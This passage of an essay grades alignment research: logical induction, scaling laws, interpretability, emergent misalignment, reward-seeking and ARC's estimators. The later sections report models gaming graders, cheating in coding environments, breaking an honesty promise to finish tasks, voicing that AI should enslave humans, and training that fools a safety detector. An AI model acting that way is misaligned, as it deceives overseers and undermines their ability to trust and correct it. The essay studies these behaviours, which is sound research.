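Logical induction, one of MIRI's most admired theoretical results, is a good case for trying out the questions. It is about logical uncertainty, which ordinary probability theory can't represent. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, a mathematical truth like this follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a conclusion must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

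*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner sets new prices every day and must buy or sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction, such as a community of mathematicians publishing checked proofs, adds to the list of known theorems.

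Traders look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. To value its holdings on day n, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the basic rules of logic and the theorems known by then. Each labelling W gives a value

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ),

where Tᵢ stands for the trades on day i, including the cash spent or received. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit, over all days and all such labellings. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

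For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked at most $49.50. From then on every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and the market fails the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If mathematicians then prove that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares must be worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which one. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn how sentences are related before it can determine whether they are true.

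The market could fail to settle on a price for a sentence that refers to its own price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, because it is then false. If they could jump straight from buying to selling, there would be no price at which they stopped trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that buys a share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 must then do neither at some price in between.

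This also helped them prove that a computer can run a logical inductor. Their program combines the efficient traders into one big trader, adding more each day, and sets prices that this trader can't exploit.

Many useful properties follow from the criterion. If the price of some sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, an efficient trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60 forever, so every price must eventually settle. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, gives the general argument that if an efficient method could find a pattern not reflected in the prices, a trader could use it to exploit the market.

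### Six grades for logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues define their problem exactly, but it is a problem about reasoning, and they connect it to alignment only informally. In its 2018 update, MIRI called logical inductors an "interesting hint" about how real AI systems might reason, but acknowledged that they are not a full answer. A reviewer of one of MIRI's earlier papers on the subject objected that the paper was more about making a reasoner strong than making it safe, because a system that overlooked some patterns could be perfectly safe if it knew how uncertain to be. Logical induction therefore only partly meets the exact-problem criterion.

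"Logical Induction" clearly meets the demand for a reason, because it proves the properties it describes. It also meets the demand for generality, because those properties hold for any set of prices that meets the paper's criterion, whatever program produced them.

Logical induction also only partly meets the test on limits. The conditions are exact, but most of the guarantees describe what happens eventually, with poor bounds on how long it takes. If you replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. So nobody can use the criterion to tell whether a reasoner's current beliefs are any good.

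The result holds up under stronger optimization, within a definite limit. It covers every efficient trader, including ones nobody has thought of. A trader that needed far more computing time might still exploit the market, but designers could allow for slower traders and get a more capable reasoner that takes longer to run. The result shows only that beliefs are robust against traders. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, so the result doesn't cover an agent that optimizes the world.

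The finding gives designers almost no help in predicting how changes will affect real AI systems, so it fails the last test. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) counted even a hopelessly slow program as progress, because earlier ideal methods couldn't run on any computer and still couldn't handle mathematical conjectures.

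Supporters of deconfusion can be fairly pleased with these grades, but the findings offer only one component that is useful in theory for building a safe agent, and nothing that can be used in practice yet.

### The charge that nobody can fail the test

Experts have disagreed about logical induction. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to assess MIRI's recent work. They generally found it technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and the funder compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Logical induction was still unpublished, so only Dewey and Paul Christiano reviewed it. A year later, an outstanding machine learning researcher gave it a very positive review. That review was a large part of the reason for a new $3.75 million grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine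 Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), although the funder remained sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers in 2016 probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their opinion was weak evidence for the funder. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed 80% of the time when there is real progress and 90% of the time when there isn't. Someone who thought real progress was 50% likely should then lower that estimate only to 47% after a poor review. But a research group that explains away every poor review like this can't expect outsiders to trust it unless it names some other evidence that would count against it.

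This problem is worse because, as MIRI admitted in 2018, its progress had to be judged mostly by abstract argument. MIRI defended this by saying that its researchers had long-term models of which short-term achievements indicate progress. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but outsiders can check MIRI's progress this way only if they know what those achievements are before anyone claims to have reached them. Soares wrote that choosing which problem to pursue depended heavily on mathematical intuition, which is hard to pass on. He hoped that it would become easier to judge MIRI objectively as it built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

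Alex Altair's more recent defence, *Agent foundations* (2025), does without experiments. He describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Researchers want to understand something in the real world, but powerful agents don't exist yet, and he thinks today's AI models don't show the behavior he studies, so he finds it hard to imagine a relevant experiment. He follows the example of Alan Turing, who worked out what computers can and can't do in 1936 by thinking about computation in general.

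A commenter replied that a researcher who has no use for experiments can't find out that a theory is wrong for its purpose. Humans and current AI models are both somewhat agentic, and the models are easy to test. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems. People also remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Another commenter, aysja, answered by listing ideas that came largely from reasoning, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's thought experiments about relativity. The first commenter responded that scientists accepted and improved such theories only by testing them.

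A proof can't show that a definition fits the world, but agreement between independent definitions can be evidence that it does. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel approached computation in quite different ways, and logicians proved that their three definitions covered exactly the same calculations. That gave people good reason to think that Turing had found something real, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Researchers in agent foundations could look for similar agreement, but so far they have no definition of an agent on which several independent approaches agree.

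Altair also cites the first nuclear chain reaction, which physicists got mostly right on the first attempt. This example favours his critic, because the physicists had already taken measurements on many smaller piles of uranium and graphite. Some researchers in the field also disagree with Altair about experiments, and want a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current systems.

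People who call the demand unfalsifiable mix up two claims. The first is that a particular finding meets the standard. People can be wrong about this and find out, as Soares did when he concluded that MIRI's newer research had largely failed. The second is that a superintelligence can't be safe unless its builders meet the standard. Aligning a superintelligence without such an understanding would refute this claim, but too late to guide anyone. For now, people can assess it only through the arguments for it and evidence from weaker systems, which reasonable people will weigh differently.

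### What would make two judges agree

Judges are more likely to agree if someone writes down what would count as success before the result exists. Logical induction meets this condition fairly well, because philosophers and mathematicians had been listing what they wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty for decades. In 1950, I. J. Good asked for beliefs that are roughly consistent even before a reasoner has worked everything out, and in 1967 Leonard Savage wanted probabilities to reflect how often similar claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues collected a long list of such requirements, turned one of them into their criterion, and proved that formal versions of ten others follow from it. Soares explained that the simple methods for respecting logical relationships had previously seemed incompatible with the simple methods for learning statistical patterns. A sceptic can still object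 that Garrabrant and colleagues chose the formal versions themselves.

Different questions also need different evidence. A computer can check a proof, so judges needn't argue about whether a theorem is true. To test whether a theory helps designers, its supporters can publish predictions about a planned change to an AI system and let someone else make the change. To test where a result stops applying, they can name one case just inside the boundary and another just outside it, then check whether the result holds only in the first.

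Judges should also grade each question separately and without seeing each other's answers. Two judges who chose yes, partly and no at random, each equally often, would still agree a third of the time, so agreement on 60% of the grades is only 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Nobody has yet tried this with the six questions. Judges would probably agree most about proofs and least about whether an exactly defined problem has much to do with alignment, which is also where the reviewers of MIRI's work disagreed most with its researchers.

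## Five bodies of findings put to the questions

Nobody has yet recruited judges for the six questions, so this section uses two imaginary ones. The sympathetic judge credits a finding with what it would support if its assumptions turned out to be right, while the sceptical judge counts only what researchers have already demonstrated. They grade five bodies of work, which range from a curve fitted to hundreds of training runs to mathematical results about random networks.

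### Neural scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, usually a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text or computing power. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

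Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of text, they fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by a limited network and limited text.

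Developers can use this formula to choose a design. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Training a model with a quarter of the parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly as much computing power, and the formula gives a lower loss of 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

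OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a stricter test. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Fitted curves can also lead to bad recommendations. For ten times as much computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network about 5.5 times larger, and Hoffmann and colleagues one about 3.2 times larger. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, refitted some of Hoffmann's data and got an exponent of about 0.37 for text instead of 0.28. The difference hardly matters near the original data, but with 1,000 times as much text, the last term shrinks about 13-fold with an exponent of 0.37 and about 7-fold with 0.28.

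Researchers have several explanations for the curve. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that the data vary in only d independent ways and that a larger network divides the data into smaller regions. This gives an exponent of about 4/d. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that a network learns separate skills, starting with the most useful. If the kth skill matters in a share of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then a network with n skills fails in a share proportional to 1/n^α. Both accounts produce a power law, so finding one doesn't show which account is right.

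The formula contains nothing about goals. Developers can further train one copy of a trained network to be honest and another to deceive, but the formula gives only the loss of the original network, which is the same in both cases. The loss is also an average, so rare events barely change it. If a model makes one terrible prediction per billion tokens, giving the right token a probability of one in 500 million, its loss rises by about 0.00000002.

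Both judges therefore agree on most of the grades. Scaling laws partly meet the demand for a reason, since there are competing explanations for them. They partly meet the demand for limits, since the only known limits are the range over which they have been tested, and the demand for design knowledge, since the successful predictions were about larger versions of familiar models. They also partly survive stronger optimization, since the GPT-4 prediction covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and they are partly general, since similar curves appear for images and video. The judges disagree about whether scaling laws address the exact problem. The sympathetic judge answers "partly", because she thinks it helps safety to know how soon capable systems will arrive. The sceptical judge answers "no", because how well a model predicts text doesn't show what it would do with power.

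### A small network that adds

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have come closest to a full explanation in very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind chatbots, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but only started getting the others right much later, a delay researchers call grokking.

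The network had learned to add by rotating around circles:

1. It turns each number a into an angle 2πka/113, for a fixed whole number k, and stores the sine and cosine of the angle.
2. It multiplies the sines and cosines of the two numbers and combines them into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.

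A single circle would be fragile, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance collapsed when they removed those five and did not get worse when they removed the others. They also measured the circular algorithm growing gradually during training, well before the sudden improvement on new pairs.

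*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations like this into proofs of a network's accuracy. The networks had to find the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are 16.8 million inputs, few enough to try them all. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10^47 inputs that are ten tokens long, which is far too many. An explanation shortens the proof because it covers many inputs at once, for instance by establishing that the network always attends mainly to the largest number. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees of its accuracy.

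Their main difficulty was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to assume that such errors all point in the worst direction, so the guarantee gets weaker as the errors build up through the network.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that a slightly different network solves the same addition problem with a different algorithm. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained on a more general kind of multiplication. Earlier researchers had given two explanations of how these networks work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from either, which exposed gaps in explanations that had looked convincing. Their own fuller explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input.

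Circular arithmetic also turns up in much larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a related method in three medium-sized language models. But a full account of even one large model is still far off. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside one of Anthropic's models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Small models aren't always understood either. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted.

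Both judges answer "yes" on whether this line of work provides a reason, since nobody could reasonably ask for a better one. They disagree about limits. The sympathetic judge answers "yes" because it is clear exactly which network and which inputs a proof applies to. The sceptical judge replies that a designer wants to know which algorithm the next network will learn, and that the second addition algorithm came as a surprise.

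The sympathetic judge also gives a "partly" for design, because Nanda and colleagues could say which parts of the network they could remove safely, and for generality, because of the larger models. The sceptical judge gives "no" for both, since nobody designs AI systems this way and no agent is involved. Addition is an exactly defined problem, but connecting it with alignment requires optimism. Both judges answer "no" on stronger optimization, because the explanations concern finished networks under no pressure to hide anything, and an opponent could still search for the 5% of cases that a guarantee of 95% accuracy doesn't cover.

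### Emergent misalignment

Addition networks do what their makers trained them to do, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model can learn something much broader than its training examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set that they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the selected questions.

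A control experiment suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered, not just the code itself. In this version of the data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the answers contained the same flawed code. Training on this data didn't make the model broadly misaligned.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with other harmful data in three families of models, including a model with only half a billion parameters. They also noted that experts surveyed before the original result was published had found it highly unexpected. The survey is strong evidence that nobody had a theory of fine-tuning good enough to predict the result.

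Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI soon offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activations before and after the harmful training, and found a feature associated with morally dubious characters. The model gave more misaligned answers when they strengthened this feature and fewer when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. These findings fit well with the persona vectors that Chen and colleagues used to predict the effect of flawed data.

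It leaves open why a network becomes broadly bad when it could learn to write bad code and change nothing else. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give bad advice in only one area, but they had to penalize it for changing elsewhere. The general solution got the same results with smaller changes to the weights and was more stable, so gradient descent might find it first. It remains unclear why the original training made being bad in general so easy to learn.

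MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect when models learned to cheat in realistic programming environments (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the broader misalignment, even though the model still learned to cheat. The earlier result with the computer security class had suggested this remedy, so the remedy is a modest example of design knowledge.

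Both judges accept it as such and answer "partly" on design. They also agree that people know about the effect only within the range of models and data tested. The sympathetic judge answers "yes" on whether people know why the effect occurs, because OpenAI's researchers tested a mechanism by interfering with it. The sceptical judge answers "partly", because the mechanism describes how the model represents bad behavior but doesn't settle why training brings it out.

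The question about an exact problem is harder to grade. Betley and colleagues had another model rate each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30. The procedure is precise, but "alignment" is loosely defined. The sympathetic judge accepts this as a "partly" and the sceptical judge doesn't. They split the same way on generality, since every model tested was a language model trained on similar text. They also split this way on stronger optimization, since Anthropic's experiment involved more training pressure than the original but far less than a superintelligence might involve.

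Jan Betley now suspects that the vocabulary is part of the problem. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) attempts what MIRI would call deconfusion by suggesting that we describe models through the internal computations that influence their behavior, using terms that match how training strengthens or weakens those computations.

### Models that try to please the grader

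Reinforcement learning has a theory of roughly the kind Betley asks for. In this training, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. One worry is that the model learns to pursue high scores rather than success at the task.

Researchers distinguish this reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points. The program hacks its reward but has no concept of reward. By contrast, a coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward but not hacking it.

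Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took two copies of it. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code while the company's leaders prefer single ones. The other copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often each copy uses double quotes, the measure is

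logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(leaders prefer double),

where logit R means log(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

An earlier attempt failed because the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that users would like whatever the grader liked. Putting the two parties' preferences in conflict removed that ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leaders, and it correctly identified the target in every case.

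They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against the others. The results changed much less across versions when the grader wasn't one of the two parties. In another test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete a task. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the logit scale, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

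They also found that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, became more responsive to the grader after training that encouraged reward hacking. The average shift in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. A low score wouldn't prove that a model is safe, since models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts in the middle of a task. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. One person's course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

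#### Why varied training might matter

The theory starts from the idea that training selects strategies much as evolution selects genes. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by using a habit that works only there or by figuring out what the grader rewards. The habits start with 1,000 times as much weight as the second strategy. Training consists of 1,000 updates, and whenever a strategy succeeds, the update multiplies its weight by 1.01.

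With only one environment, both strategies grow equally and the habit remains 1,000 times as common as the general strategy. If the same updates are spread over ten environments, each habit benefits from only 100 of them and grows 2.7-fold. The general strategy benefits from all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, so it ends up nearly eight times as common as any one habit.

*Physics of RL* proposed this hypothesis, with a more careful toy model, before the o3 results appeared. In that model, a tendency to think about reward can still become dominant despite being rarer at first, if the training is varied enough. One reader added that this requires an update in one environment to strengthen the tendency in the others.

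Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a general framework called trait selection decomposition, which expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training as measurable quantities. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that they verified the framework on several training set-ups and models.

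#### Accounting and forecasting

Verifying a framework like this can mean two quite different things, which a separate paper from Cambridge helps to distinguish. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how common a trait becomes after one training update. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the probability of the answer after the update divided by its probability before. Then

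change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and an update that rewards only correctness makes flattering answers 1.2 times as likely on average and other answers 0.95 times as likely. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattering answers rise to 24% because flattery happened to correlate with correctness.

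Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions that included a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right. The equation closely tracked how much the model came to be swayed by wrong hints, but to calculate ω, they needed the model from before and after each update. The equation must hold for any trait that people can measure from an answer, regardless of the training, so the experiment mainly confirms that they could estimate its terms from samples. To forecast an update's effect, they would have to calculate ω from the rewards before running the update.

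They also suggest hitchhiking as a mechanism for emergent misalignment. That is plausible, but the equation would also hold if fine-tuning on insecure code had made a model kinder, so it doesn't explain why the model became worse.

The prediction about varied training is much easier to prove wrong, but the o3 experiment doesn't test it. Højmark and colleagues followed a single run and didn't compare varied training with narrow training. The upward trend they found fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that models gradually learn more about graders. To test the prediction properly, someone could train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand, and publish the expected difference in reward-seeking before training starts.

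Until someone passes a test like that, the sceptical judge gives this work a "no" on design, and the sympathetic judge gives it a "partly" because developers already know from the theory what to vary. They split the same way on stronger optimization and generality. The mathematics applies to any amount of training in any system trained this way, but the rising trend comes from one run, and Olmo 3 didn't show the effect.

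Højmark and colleagues do well on the exact problem. They define a recognized danger in alignment through a measurable response to a changed belief, so the sympathetic judge says "yes". The sceptical judge says "partly", because a forgetful reward-seeker would pass. Both judges say "partly" on the reason and the limits.

### ARC's estimators

All of these experiments measure behavior by running a model many times, so they could miss a disaster that happens once in a billion runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, hopes to deduce such risks from the network's weights.

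ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates, which are made without assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by one of ARC's researchers, illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2^30 (about a billion) is given a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers at random and their values add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04, on the assumption that the other numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers cancel out, because nothing known favors either value.

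The mechanistic estimate is much better here. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis implies that the average over the first N numbers shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, as it would for independent coin tosses. For N = 2^30, 1/√N is about 0.00003. ARC accepts that such assumptions can fail, but expects every failure to have some structure behind it that people could describe and use to improve the estimate.

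#### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that some mechanistic procedure, given suitable advice, has a mean squared error no higher than that of random sampling for any computing budget. The advice would describe whatever structure the network has learned.

The best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (simple networks made of successive layers of neurons) with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate such a network's average output over normally distributed random inputs without running the network. For wide networks, which have many neurons in each layer, this method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

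A single neuron is enough to see how this can work. Suppose it has two independent inputs, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies them by 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The total is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is exactly

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995.

Someone who estimated this by sampling would need about 85,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

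The inputs to the next layer are no longer normal. But each neuron adds up many of them, and the sum of many roughly independent numbers is close to normal, especially if the layer is wide. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks the mean, the variance and finer details of the distribution from one layer to the next. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the basic algorithm dates from 2022, but the details that made it accurate came only after ARC set the goal of beating sampling.

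ARC has applied similar ideas to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. *Competing with sampling* also discusses progress on trained two-layer networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes to people who improve the algorithms for random networks. Unlike most work on agent foundations, this research has a score that outsiders can try to beat.

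#### From averages to catastrophes

ARC hopes to use its estimators in four steps:

1. Watch a network's training and record each new structure as it forms.
2. Turn those records into advice for the estimator.
3. Use the estimator to calculate the probability that the model will do something catastrophic.
4. Train the model to make that probability acceptably small.

The first step is necessary because people may not be able to find the structure afterwards. Most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a finished network were scrambled like that, people couldn't find the structure by examining its weights.

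The third step would be a big advance on testing, but the matching sampling principle is weaker than it seems for very rare events. Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. With a million samples, the mean squared error of sampling is about 10^−15. Always answering "zero" gives a squared error of 10^−18, which is a thousand times smaller. Sampling becomes more accurate than this only after about a billion samples. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock that almost never opens. An estimator could therefore match sampling at every practical number of samples and still give no warning of a catastrophe.

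ARC's researchers know that rare events need separate attention and have worked on them directly. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use a model's internals do better than plain sampling, and ARC's latest paper also includes a demonstration on random networks. But a safety case would need the estimator to get the size of a tiny probability roughly right, which is a stricter requirement than a small squared error.

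The fourth step again raises the problem of training against a detector. If the estimator misses some kinds of danger, training may lower the estimate by producing those kinds instead of making the model safer. ARC proposes to build an estimator that stays accurate even when training strongly favors models whose danger it underestimates. This is the right requirement, but no one has built an estimator that meets it.

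No one has extended the best result to the networks people use, either. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls trained networks "clearly essential" for practical use. The difficulty is fundamental, because training gives a network the kind of structure that random weights lack. In the overview, ARC's researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use learned structure, and writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". This is a rare case of researchers in this area saying in advance what would count against them. The researcher also concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and has spent very little time on what a model should be aligned to.

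The judges grade the result about random networks rather than the wider principle, which is still a conjecture. Both answer "yes" on the reason, because the mathematics explains why the method works. They answer "partly" on the exact problem, because ARC has defined average output exactly but hasn't yet carried out its plan to connect it to catastrophe. They answer "no" on stronger optimization, because nobody has optimized a random network for anything.

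They disagree about the rest. On limits, the sympathetic judge says "yes" because the conditions are clear. The sceptical judge says "partly" because the accuracy is an average over random networks, so any particular network could be an exception. On design, the sympathetic judge says "partly" because ARC has shown on a small scale that it can train a network using these estimates in place of samples. On generality, the same judge is impressed that related methods work on logic puzzles as well as networks. The sceptical judge says "no" on both design and generality because none of these systems is an agent or anything a company would build.

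In the table, a single grade means that the judges agree. Where there are two, the sympathetic judge's comes first.

| Question | Scaling laws | Small networks explained | Emergent misalignment | Reward-seeking | ARC's estimators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact problem | Partly / No | Partly / No | Partly / No | Yes / Partly | Partly |
| 2. Reason | Partly | Yes | Yes / Partly | Partly | Yes |
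| 3. Limits | Partly | Yes / Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes / Partly |
| 4. Stronger optimization | Partly | No | Partly / No | Partly / No | No |
| 5. Design | Partly | Partly / No | Partly | Partly / No | Partly / No |
| 6. Generality | Partly | Partly / No | Partly / No | Partly / No | Partly / No |
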